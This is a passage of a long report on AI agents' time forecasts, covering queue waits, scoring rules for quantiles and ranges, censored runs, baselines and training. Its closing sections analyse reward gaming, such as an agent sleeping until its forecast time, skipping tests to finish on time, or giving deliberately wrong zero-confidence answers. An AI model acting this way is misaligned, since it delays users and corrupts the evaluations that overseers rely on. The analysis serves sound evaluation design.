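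The largest body of evidence concerns the cost of building projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, brought the method into transport planning, and Britain made it compulsory for major public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that British transport projects approved after that went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% for large public projects in an earlier government study. The transport budgets were meant to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners used simulations without reference classes and aimed for 70%, only 53% of projects stayed within budget.

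The comparison is imperfect because the earlier British figure covers many kinds of public project, not only transport, and Park's data exclude cancelled projects. The improvement was in the average error, not the scatter. Cost overruns in the British projects had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the method didn't make individual projects predictable.

There is less evidence about time. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that reference classes gave better forecasts of both cost and duration than simulation or a standard method based on progress so far. But according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, that test used a single construction project, and reference classes did better only when the past projects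 were similar enough. The review found generally positive but mixed results. In Iceland, for example, the road authority's existing forecasts were accurate enough that there was no clear reason to switch.

Using all of a company's CI runs as the class would provide plenty of data, but it would mix two-minute checks with three-hour builds. Runs of the same workflow on the same branch are more comparable, but there are fewer of them. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but less reliable because fewer projects were left.

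One system for serving agents starts with a narrow class of past runs and widens it when necessary. The system, described in *JS2* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), predicted how many steps an agent had left by averaging past runs that were at the same step of the same kind of task and had shown the same recent signs of errors, retries or completion. If no past run matched, it dropped the less recent signs, and then all of them. Given two tasks, it correctly predicted which had more steps left 84% of the time. This helps decide which task to run first, but Wen and colleagues predicted steps because time is harder to predict. For a 90% forecast, an agent should widen the class long before it runs out of matches.

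The user may have reasons to think that a task will be quicker than its class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting the forecast for such reasons can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove, and recommends it only when there is strong evidence. An approver who is at her desk and has agreed to look now is strong evidence, but a change that looks simple counts only if the agent's log shows that changes it judged simple were approved faster.

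### When the current queue is better than history

History is most useful at the start, when the agent knows little about the case. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a comparison of cost forecasts for 420 Turkish public buildings. Reference classes gave the best forecasts before the design existed, and models using project details did better afterwards. For a queue, the equivalent detail is the number of jobs ahead.

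An agent about to join a queue it can see should base its forecast mainly on the number of jobs ahead. That number is still useful if the agent has work to finish before it joins. On the test machine from the earlier examples, jobs average 10 minutes and utilisation is 90%. Suppose nine jobs are ahead when the agent still needs 20 minutes to finish its fix. In that time, about two jobs will finish and nearly as many will arrive, so the expected wait after joining is about 88 minutes. Its standard deviation is about 35 minutes, compared with 30 if the agent joined immediately and 99 if it knew only the utilisation.

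The queue count stays useful for longer when the machine is busier. On this machine, the effect of today's queue fades over about 63 hours at 90% utilisation, but over about two hours at 50%. If an agent will submit a test to a quiet pipeline tomorrow, it can usually ignore the current queue and use past waits at the same time of day. It should also prefer past waits if the queue doesn't run jobs in order, as on many computing clusters.

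The agent can often use both the current queue length and past waits by restricting the reference class to jobs that joined a queue of similar length. If it has only the latest wait and a long-run average, it can weight them by the correlation between successive waits, as Bassamboo and Ibrahim recommend. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Bordley in which a statistical combination of a reference class and a detailed model had smaller errors than either alone.

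### What waiting does to the remaining time

Time that passes without an answer is also information, because it rules out the shortest durations. In the worked example, suppose that the agent asked for approval an hour ago and has heard nothing. The approval can no longer be one of those that take 30 minutes. Of the remaining 40%, three quarters take 240 minutes and one quarter take 960, so the agent has another 180 or 900 minutes to wait. The expected further wait is

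$$0.75 \times 180 + 0.25 \times 900 = 360 \text{ minutes}$$

The agent's original forecast was an expected total of 186 minutes. It averaged the 60% of cases that end after 30 minutes with the 40% that now have an expected total of 420 minutes (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 420 = 186). The original forecast wasn't wrong, because it already allowed for the longer cases.

For any history, the agent can find the chance of waiting at least *x* minutes more after *t* minutes from the share of past waits that lasted that long:

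$$P(T > t + x \mid T > t) = \frac{P(T > t + x)}{P(T > t)}$$

Whether the remaining time shrinks depends on the type of wait. Each wait in this table has a mean of 75 minutes at the start:

| Type of wait | Expected further wait at the start | After 30 min | After 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that take 60 to 90 minutes, all equally likely | 75 min | 45 min | 15 min |
| Equally likely to end in any minute | 75 min | 75 min | 75 min |
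| Approver at her desk (mean 10 min) or in meetings (mean 140 min), equally likely | 75 min | 132 min | 140 min |

Tests do a fairly fixed amount of work, so each minute that passes leaves less to do. In the second row, the time already waited doesn't help predict the time remaining, so the agent should keep forecasting another 75 minutes. In the third row, a long silence suggests that the approver is in meetings. After 30 minutes without a reply, the chance that she is at her desk has fallen from 50% to 6%.

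The passage of time alone never moves the expected finishing time earlier, even when the remaining time shrinks. For the tests, the expected finishing time stays at 75 minutes after the start, and for the other two waits it moves later. An agent needs new information, such as a shorter queue or a message from the approver, to forecast an earlier finish.

Some waits never end, because the approver missed the notification or has left the company. If 5% of requests in the worked example never get an answer, the chance that a request still waiting is one of them rises to 12% after one hour and 34% after four. At that point, the agent should suggest a reminder or another authorised approver as well as revising its forecast.

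The agent should revise its forecast whenever a stage ends, a test fails, someone gives it a new time, or a time it has promised passes without a result. Constant updates would be of little use to the user and would require more polling. A sensible compromise is to schedule one check for when most quick answers would have arrived, which in the example is soon after 30 minutes.

### What to tell the user

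The agent should tell the user how much of the time is work and how much is waiting, since the user may be able to shorten the wait. It should also state what the forecast assumes and when it will revise the forecast. It should round the times, because "5 hours and 40 minutes" suggests more precision than a few dozen past cases can support.

For the worked example, with the one-in-four chance of a failed test run included, the agent could write:

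> I expect about 20 minutes of work. The change then has to pass the tests and get your colleague's approval, and waiting for approval will take most of the time. There's about a 50% chance that it will be approved within 2¼ hours and an 85% chance within 6 hours. About one approval in ten takes 16 hours, so it could be tomorrow. I based these estimates on the last 40 changes to this project. They allow for failed tests but assume that there are no outages and that your colleague is working today. If you know when your colleague is free, I can give you a better estimate. I'll update you when the tests finish, and again if I've had no answer an hour after asking for approval.

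If the tests pass and an hour goes by without an answer, the update could be:

> My work is finished and the tests passed. I asked for approval an hour ago but haven't had an answer. There's now about a 75% chance of approval within 3 hours. If it doesn't come by then, it will probably take until tomorrow. If this is urgent, you could message your colleague or ask someone else who can approve it. I'll write again when I get an answer, or in 3 hours if I don't.

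## How should time forecasts be scored?

Testers should ask an agent for quantiles of its finishing time, such as the times by which it is 50% and 90% likely to finish, and score them with a proper scoring rule, which gives the agent its best expected score when it states what it believes. Testers also need to count runs that stopped early and compare the agent with simple baselines. The case for these methods comes from mathematical proofs and their use in weather forecasting. No available test applies them to agents waiting in real queues.

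### What common error measures reward

Suppose an agent knows that a task is equally likely to take 30, 60 or 120 minutes. If it can give only one number, its best answer depends on how the testers measure errors. In the table, *x* is the forecast and *y* is the actual time.

| Measure | Formula | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\lvert x-y\rvert$ | 60 min (the median) |
| Squared error | $(x-y)^2$ | 70 min (the mean) |
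| Error as a share of the actual time | $\lvert x-y\rvert / y$ | 30 min |
| Error as a share of the forecast | $\lvert x-y\rvert / x$ | 120 min |
| Deviation factor (geometric mean) | $\max(x/y,\;y/x)$ | 60 min (the median) |

Squared error rewards forecasting the mean because it weights large misses heavily. Dividing the error by the actual time favours low forecasts, since a forecast that is too low cannot be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Dividing by the forecast instead favours high forecasts.

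The wrong measure can rank a constant guess above a skilled forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows this with a simulated asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices were generated and gave the true mean each day. Two others each repeated one number every day, one very low and the other high. The skilled forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the low guess had the lowest absolute error by a narrow margin, and the high guess had the lowest error as a share of the forecast. Neither constant guess could beat a forecaster who had the same knowledge, was told the measure in advance and chose the best number for it. Gneiting concludes that testers should either announce the measure in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the median.

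Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how many minutes a task would take, without saying whether they wanted a median, a mean or a safe upper limit. Their main score, the geometric mean of the deviation factors, rewards reporting the median. If an agent's beliefs follow a bell curve on the log scale, and it is as uncertain as Fable's forecast errors suggest it should be, its mean would be about twice its median. An agent that reported its mean would therefore seem to overestimate by a factor of two. That could explain the bias of Fable and Astra, though not all of Sol's. Asking for "a time you have a 50% chance of meeting" would remove the ambiguity.

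The deviation factor measures relative error. A forecast of two minutes for a four-minute task gets the same score as a forecast of two hours for a four-hour task, although only the second is likely to upset a user's plans. The factor is useful for comparing forecasts across tasks of very different lengths. It doesn't work for queueing delays on their own, because a job that starts immediately has a delay of zero, which makes the factor infinite.

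### Scoring quantiles, ranges and whole distributions

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, marks a forecast *q* for the quantile τ:

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For a 90% forecast, the loss is 0.9 for each minute the task finishes after the forecast time and 0.1 for each minute it finishes before. Moving the forecast one minute later lowers the loss by 0.9 if the task finishes late and raises it by 0.1 if it doesn't. These effects balance when the chance of being late is 10%, so an agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting the time by which it believes the task has a 90% chance of finishing. For a 50% forecast (τ = 0.5), the loss is half the absolute error.

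Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proposed the interval score for ranges. If the range from *l* to *u* should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, with equal chances of a miss on either side, the score is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)_+ +\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)_+$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. A narrow range scores well if it contains the outcome. For an 80% range, each minute the outcome falls outside the range adds the same penalty as ten minutes of width. For a 90% range, it adds the same penalty as 20 minutes of width. The score equals the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α.

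If the agent gives a whole distribution, testers can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^\infty \big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability of finishing by time *t*, and the second term changes from 0 to 1 when the task finishes. Suppose the agent gives 30, 60 and 120 minutes a probability of one third each, and the task takes 60 minutes. Between 30 and 60 minutes, the forecast gives a one-third chance that the task is done when it isn't, which adds (1/3)² × 30 = 3.3. Between 60 and 120 minutes, it gives a one-third chance that the task is unfinished when it is done, which adds (1/3)² × 60 = 6.7. The CRPS is therefore 10 minutes.

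Averaged over the three possible durations, this forecast scores 20 minutes. A single forecast of 60 minutes scores 30, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Testers can therefore compare an agent that gives a distribution with one that gives a single time. The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains, so testers can approximate it from a few well-spaced quantiles.

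These scores are in minutes, so one 16-hour approval can outweigh a hundred short builds. Testers can reduce this effect by taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the quantile loss. Gneiting's general form for quantile scores allows this because the logarithm keeps times in the same order. Adding a minute to both times first keeps the logarithm defined when a delay is zero. It makes sense to report both scores, because the ordinary one is closer to what a user loses and the logarithmic one shows whether the agent also forecasts short tasks well.

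### Plausible scores that mislead

BAGEN, by Lin and colleagues, scores each range by multiplying its coverage by its tightness. Coverage is 1 if the range contains the actual remaining cost *R* and 0 if it doesn't. Tightness is 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to *R*, with a minimum of 0. Both are desirable, but multiplying them favours ranges that are too narrow. The comparison below is an analysis of the formula, not a result from the paper, and assumes that the remaining cost is equally likely to be 30, 60 or 120.

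| Range | Coverage × tightness (higher is better) | Interval score for an 80% range (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 only | 1/3 | 300 |
| 30–60 | 1/6 | 230 |
| 30–120 | 1/12 | 90 |

The range from 30 to 120 always contains the outcome, yet it scores worst in BAGEN. Its tightness is zero when the outcome is 30 or 60, because its width of 90 is larger than the outcome, and only 1/4 when the outcome is 120. The single guess of 60 is right one time in three, and it gets full marks when it is right. The interval score ranks the three answers in the opposite order.

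With more realistic costs, a single exact guess would almost never be right, but the best range is still very narrow. If the agent's uncertainty covers a wide span and is roughly even on the log scale, a range from *l* to *kl* has an expected score proportional to

$$\ln k-\frac{(k-1)^2}{k}$$

The score is highest when *k* is about 1.6, however uncertain the agent is. If an agent were as uncertain as Fable's errors in minutes imply, a range with that *k* would contain the outcome only about one time in six. Lin and colleagues also report how often the ranges contained the true value, so their finding that agents' ranges miss too often doesn't depend on this score.

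Reporting coverage and average width separately can still make a worse method look better. In a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, three methods gave 95% ranges for 100,000 outcomes, all with about 95% coverage. The method with the narrowest ranges on average shrank them to a point when the outcome was most uncertain. The interval score ranked it below a method whose ranges were about 6% wider on average but widened as uncertainty grew.

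Gneiting and Raftery found a similar problem with real forecasts of air pressure. Five runs of one weather model, each started from a different estimate of current conditions, differed too little, so their spread understated the uncertainty. Four proper scores were best with the spread widened by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. An improper score, the probability given to pressures within one millibar of the outcome, was best with the spread shrunk to 2% of its original width. Scoring agents on the probability they give to times within ten minutes of the actual time would also reward forecasts that are too narrow.

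### Runs that stop before they finish

Testers often stop runs at a time limit, and users cancel runs they no longer need. Leaving these censored runs out of the scoring makes accurate forecasts look too long and underestimates look correct.

Suppose the task that takes 30, 60 or 120 minutes has a 90-minute limit, so a third of runs never finish. The table gives the average quantile loss for two forecasts of the 90% time.

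| 90% forecast | No time limit | Stopped runs left out | Forecast and outcome cut at 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 19 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 120 min | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |

The correct 90% time is 120 minutes. When the testers leave out the stopped runs, the 60-minute forecast looks five times as good, even though the task has a one-in-three chance of taking longer than 60 minutes.

The last column uses a method from *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026). If the limit is fixed in advance, testers replace any forecast or outcome beyond it with the limit, then apply the usual score. This restores the correct order of the two forecasts. But it can't distinguish a forecast of 120 minutes from one of 500, because both become 90 minutes. Testing 90% forecasts requires a limit late enough for at least 90% of runs to finish.

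The same method can handle tasks that fail. If an agent estimates a 47% chance that it will never produce a working fix, its forecast probability of finishing levels off at 53%. Testers can choose a horizon, such as one week, and calculate the CRPS up to that point, counting a failed task as unfinished throughout. This prevents the common mistake of treating an agent that gives up after five minutes as having finished a five-minute task.

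When runs stop at different times, testers can use a Kaplan–Meier curve, which counts each run until it stops, to estimate how many would have finished. Suppose an agent makes ten approval requests. Four get an answer in the first hour, and the agent then withdraws two. Two of the remaining four get an answer in the second hour. Leaving out the withdrawn requests gives 6 out of 8, or 75%, answered within two hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes the withdrawn requests in the first hour, when 60% of the requests went unanswered. Half of those remaining went unanswered in the second hour, so an estimated 30% would still be waiting after two hours and 70% would have an answer. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these curves to agent runs limited to 20 steps.

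Another correction gives more weight to runs that had little chance of being followed to the end. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses it to set upper bounds on the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task. They note that counting every stopped run as a miss makes the bounds too high, while ignoring stopped runs makes them too low. Their method randomly chooses which runs to follow as far as the bound. If a run with a one-in-four chance of selection is selected and misses its bound, it counts as four misses. On average, this weighting gives the correct miss rate.

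The researchers tested the method on software repairs, information retrieval and instruction following, aiming for bounds that held 90% of the time. On the software data, the uncorrected bounds held less often than that, and a simple weighted correction made them too loose. The full method, which also estimates the outcome of runs it doesn't follow, came close to 90% with tighter bounds. A company could apply it by continuing some cancelled runs in a sandbox, but this wouldn't work for approvals, since a colleague won't review a change that the agent has withdrawn.

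Both the Kaplan–Meier curve and the weighting assume that, given what the testers know about the task, the reason a run was stopped is unrelated to how long it would have taken. A fixed limit meets this condition, but a user's cancellation because the agent seems stuck does not. The weights must also be correct. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* proves that one weighted version of the quantile loss is proper only with correct weights, and Jonkers and colleagues found that scores using weights taken from the forecast can rank a wrong forecast above the true one.

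Selection can also distort the data that testers treat as the truth. METR, a research group, rates AI systems by how long people need for the tasks the systems can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR calculates these times only from people's successful attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the times are too short. An agent's history of approved changes can likewise make waits look too short if it omits changes that are still waiting.

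### Baselines and skill scores

An average loss of 30 minutes could be excellent for approvals and terrible for two-minute builds. Testers therefore need to know how well a simple method does on the same tasks. They should use at least three baselines:

| Baseline | What an agent must do to beat it |
|---|---|
| The median of all earlier tasks, as a constant guess | Tell long tasks from short ones |
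| The historical median for the type of task | Learn something from the particular case |
| The queue's own published estimate | Improve on what the user could already look up |

For a 90% forecast, the first two baselines should use the 90th percentile of the same records instead of the median. All the baselines can use only information that was available when the agent made its forecast.

The constant guess can be hard to beat. Opus 4.8's nearly constant forecasts on ProgramBench were often close, and always answering "immediately" would have worked for most jobs on the Cirrus cluster. For forecasts during a task, Lin and colleagues used a different simple baseline, which assumed that resource use would continue at its average rate so far. In the warehouse simulation, agents usually forecast storage use better than this baseline did, but for money the baseline was often about as good.

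A skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{agent's average loss}}{\text{baseline's average loss}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. In the token forecasts by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored −0.06 with the trained model as the baseline.

Testers should average the agent's losses and the baseline's losses over many tasks before dividing one by the other. If they divide task by task, a single task on which the baseline is almost exact can dominate the result. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying loss is. For yes-or-no forecasts, though, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

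*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) reduced this problem by fixing the reference forecast, and the scale it sets, before the outcome was known. Its agents forecast figures for a simulated food delivery company, and the score combines the error of the median with an interval score. A missing forecast gets −200, the lowest possible score, so agents can't improve their average by skipping hard cases. But once a forecast is bad enough to score −200, further error loses no more points, so an agent that expects to do badly could gain by forecasting an unlikely outcome.

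### A test with real queues

To test forecasts of wall-clock time, researchers could combine real agent work with waits simulated from CI and approval records. The agent would fix a bug in a sandbox while a timer measured its working time. It would then submit the fix to a simulated pipeline that replays the jobs a real pipeline received, with their original arrival and service times. Replaying the jobs instead of their recorded waits would let the agent's own submissions lengthen the queue. A simulated clock would skip the waits, so testing an overnight approval would not require waiting overnight.

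Researchers could vary the load by changing the number of test machines. Removing one of ten machines raises utilisation from 81% to 90% without altering the daily pattern of arrivals. The agent's forecasts should rise with the load, and rise much faster near full capacity. For approvals, the simulation could draw recorded waits in working hours from the same project and start the same task at different times of day.

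The test should score forecasts of working time, waiting time and total time separately. If an agent forecasts 30 minutes too much work and 30 minutes too little waiting, the errors cancel in the total, but the total will be wrong when the queue changes. Scoring the parts separately requires detailed timestamps, including when each request to the model begins, when the first token arrives and when the last token arrives. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, without streamed responses, its researchers could not separate time spent queueing for the model from time spent generating the response.

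Each task should also be run with different information about the queue: none, the utilisation, the number of jobs ahead, a log of past waits, and the published estimate. This would show whether a poor forecast comes from missing information or from failing to use it. For the single test machine at 90% utilisation, the best possible forecast has an average error of about 69 minutes if the agent knows nothing about the current queue and about 20 minutes if it knows the number of jobs ahead (assuming random arrivals and exponential service times). An agent whose error falls only from 100 minutes to 90 when it learns that number is failing to use most of the information.

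The agent should forecast and work in separate sessions, as in AgentTime. To test revised forecasts, researchers could stop a recorded run at several points, such as when the task joins the queue and after an hour without an answer, and ask the agent how much time remains. Lin and colleagues used this method to test forecasts of remaining tokens.

The test also needs many tasks, submitted on separate occasions. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 90% forecasts for 100 independent tasks, typically between 87 and 93 of them will hold. With 400 tasks, the typical error falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5. Tasks submitted on the same busy afternoon share one backlog, so 100 of them provide much less evidence than 100 tasks submitted on different days.

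Among existing benchmarks, AgentTime comes closest to what is needed for working time, because it compares forecasts in minutes with real runs. BAGEN includes ranges and repeated forecasts, and Argo-Bench uses a nearly proper score with a reference forecast, but neither includes queues of real jobs. *CoworkerBench* (2026) puts agents in a simulated organisation with deadlines, delays and a working day that ends. Its clock depends on the agent's actions instead of the model's speed, which makes results repeatable but leaves out part of what a wall-clock forecast has to predict. The clock also can't represent a process that runs alongside the agent, such as tests that continue while the agent updates the documentation.

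The best records of real queues come from the cluster studies by Nurmi and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. Both studies used their records to test statistical methods, but not agents. The easiest first step would be to give an agent the information those methods had when a job was submitted, ask by what time the job has a 50% and a 90% chance of starting, and score those answers against the recorded wait.

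## Can agents be trained to give honest time estimates?

Training can bring an agent's stated confidence much closer to its real success rate, and it can improve some forecasts of token use. The evidence that it improves forecasts in minutes is weaker, and none of the available studies trains agents on real queues. Time estimates are also harder to train than confidence, because an agent controls when it finishes. If training rewards only accurate forecasts, an agent can earn the reward by sleeping until the time it predicted. An honest estimate states how long the agent expects to take if it works normally and delivers the result as soon as it is ready.

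### One correction in the prompt

The simplest intervention is to tell a model how wrong its estimate was. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 forecast and complete five tasks, told it how far off one forecast was, and gave it five new tasks. His example of such feedback is a forecast of 120 seconds for a task that took 28.8 seconds, 4.2 times too long. The average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times.

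The second five tasks were different from the first, so it isn't clear how much the feedback helped. If one task in the first set took two seconds and was forecast to take a minute, it alone would have added six to the average. Forecasts for individual tasks were still off by a factor of two to four after the feedback. Dividing each forecast by 4.2 would have reduced the first average to about 3.1, and a harness can do that division without the model.

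### Training a small model to forecast tokens

BAGEN has the most detailed training results. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on recorded games of Sokoban with a budget of 2,500 tokens. As in their tests of larger models, the model gave a range for the remaining tokens or answered "impossible" at various points in each game. The test set contained 380 such points, and "impossible" was the correct answer for half of them.

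The first stage was supervised training on 794 examples with correct answers. For the feasible points, the researchers centred each range on the true number of remaining tokens and tried several widths. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 16 answers to each prompt and the training made the better-scoring answers more likely. If *r* tokens remained and the model gave a range from *L* to *H*, the reward was

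$$R=\begin{cases}1.8\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{H-L}{r}\right) & \text{if the range contains } r\\[2mm] 0.2 & \text{for a correct “impossible”}\\[1mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is how often the model correctly judged whether success was possible, and coverage is the share of feasible points where the range contained the true number.

| Training | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean reward |
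|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 0.021 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Examples with ranges of ±10% | 90.3% | 26.3% | 0.277 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 27.9% | 0.289 |
| Examples with ranges of ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 0.210 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 0.264 |
| Examples with ranges of ±100 tokens | 90.5% | 52.6% | 0.095 |
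| The same, then reinforcement learning | 90.3% | 13.2% | 0.126 |
| Examples with ranges of ±1,000 tokens | 86.3% | 96.8% | 0.073 |

Supervised examples raised accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Guessing would have given 50%, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format, as Lin and colleagues suggest.

With reinforcement learning alone, the model ended up answering "impossible" every time, which is understandable given the reward. That answer earns 0.2 on half the points, or 0.100 on average. The untrained model's ranges contained the true number only 10.5% of the time, so they would have averaged just 0.095 even if every correct range had been perfectly narrow. The model needed the supervised examples before giving a range could earn more reward than answering "impossible".

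Lin and colleagues report that coverage reached only 47% after both stages. This resulted more from what they rewarded than from a limit on what the model could learn. Examples with very wide ranges produced 97% coverage, but a range 2,000 tokens wide earns no reward unless more than 2,000 tokens remain. In the ±100 version, reinforcement learning increased the reward while coverage fell from 52.6% to 13.2%. Like BAGEN's test score, this reward favours ranges that are too narrow. The interval score would not, but Lin and colleagues didn't try it as a reward.

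The results on other tasks were mixed. Coverage reached 57% for questions that require several searches and 79% for costs in the warehouse simulation, but it was zero after training on SWE-bench, the closest of these tasks to a coding agent's usual work. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward, so a company would probably have to train on its own kind of task.

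### Rewarding honest confidence

Training has worked better for a simpler forecast, the probability that an answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7B model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The usual reward is one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing confidently. The researchers subtracted the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events:

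$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the usual reward answered 63.0% of questions correctly. Its confidence differed from its success rate by 37 percentage points on average, as much as if it had always claimed certainty. With the new reward, the gap fell to 3 points and accuracy to 62.1%.

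Most of this improvement came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty narrowed the gap only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even without that analysis. On six other sets of questions, however, its average gap was 21 points, which was much better than the 46 points after conventional training but still too large for a user who wants to rely on a 90% forecast.

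The first term of the reward is essential. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model honestly states *p*, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first term, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A model could then get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may learn to do this when training rewards calibration alone.

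Some proper scoring rules don't prevent this, even with the first term. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty. An honest answer with 50% confidence would earn an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues therefore prove their result only for bounded scores. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise limits the guarantee to a particular class of proper scoring rules.

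### From confidence to minutes

We can adapt this method to time by asking the agent for the probability that a task will finish by a deadline. "Will the change be approved by 17:00?" is a yes-or-no question, so the Brier score applies directly. Averaging that score over every deadline up to a chosen horizon gives the CRPS divided by the horizon, which lies between 0 and 1.

That bound matters when the reward also includes task success. Suppose a successful task earns 100 points, and the agent loses 0.9 points for every minute the task runs past its 90% time. A single three-hour overrun would lose it 162 points. On tasks with very unpredictable waits, an agent could score higher by giving up immediately and forecasting failure. Scoring only up to a horizon, and keeping the largest possible penalty below the reward for success, removes that incentive.

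Training examples are slower to collect for time estimates than for confidence estimates. A program can check an answer in a fraction of a second, but an approval may take a day and provides only one duration. Lin and colleagues got more examples from each run by asking for forecasts at several points. This would also work for a recorded CI build or approval, although forecasts from the same run are closely related, so they don't count as independent examples.

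Adding a reward for task success discourages deliberate failure, because a model loses its point for correctness when it gives a wrong answer. But the reward doesn't discourage an agent from delaying its result to match a time forecast, because a bug fix is just as good if the agent sleeps for five minutes before submitting it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an agent forecasts that a fix will take 15 minutes and finishes it in 10. If it delivers the fix immediately, its forecast is five minutes off. If it sleeps for five minutes first, it scores perfectly for accuracy, but the user waits five minutes longer than necessary. The user may also conclude that such fixes take 15 minutes and plan the next one accordingly.

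Uncertainty makes this strategy more attractive. If the work is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, the best honest single forecast is 20 minutes, with an average error of 6.7 minutes. An agent that always forecasts 30 minutes and sleeps until then has no error, but it raises the average finishing time from 20 minutes to 30. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they assume the forecaster can't change the outcome.

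Besides sleeping, an agent has other ways to control how long a task takes. If it is running late, it could skip its last tests to finish on time. It could also choose a slow method because its duration is easier to predict.

A forecast of failure can also be self-fulfilling if the harness stops any agent that answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues could measure the effect because they had recordings of the full runs. Stopping at the first such answer would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. But between 2.2% and 6.6% of the forecasts made during successful runs were also "impossible". In live use, the harness would have stopped those runs, so the wrong forecasts would have appeared correct.

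*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies this kind of problem and calls a prediction stable if it is still the best prediction for the outcomes it produces. For an agent that sleeps until its forecast time, every forecast of 10 minutes or more is stable on a 10-minute task. Forecasts of 10 minutes and three hours would both be perfectly accurate, but only the 10-minute forecast is useful to the user.

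Retraining an agent on its recent durations may not correct overestimates. If a task takes 10 minutes and the agent forecasts 5, the recorded duration is 10 and the next forecast rises to 10. If the agent forecasts 15 and sleeps until then, the recorded duration is 15 and the forecast never changes. Current agents mostly overestimate their working time, so training would usually start with the kind of error that persists.

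Weaker effects can fade with retraining. If a task needs 10 minutes and the agent uses only 60% of its spare time, a forecast of 15 minutes leads to a duration of 13. Retraining on each new duration produces forecasts of 13, 11.8 and 11.1 minutes, approaching 10. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if outcomes don't react too strongly to predictions and the loss function is well behaved. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs is riskier, because it directly reinforces any behaviour that improves the score, including sleeping.

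### Agents can already work to a set time

Tests show that some agents can control their finishing time well enough to do this. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for the full period requested and complete it as well as they could, though the agents were free to stop early. They gave most tasks three periods, each about four times as long as the one before. Overall, the periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The last column compares runs of the same task.

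| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed regardless of the request, while Astra closely adjusted its runtime to fit the request. The difference remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so it came mainly from the models.

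If Astra treated its own forecast as a set time, the typical deviation of its forecasts could fall from 2.9 to about 1.2, even if it learned nothing new about the tasks.

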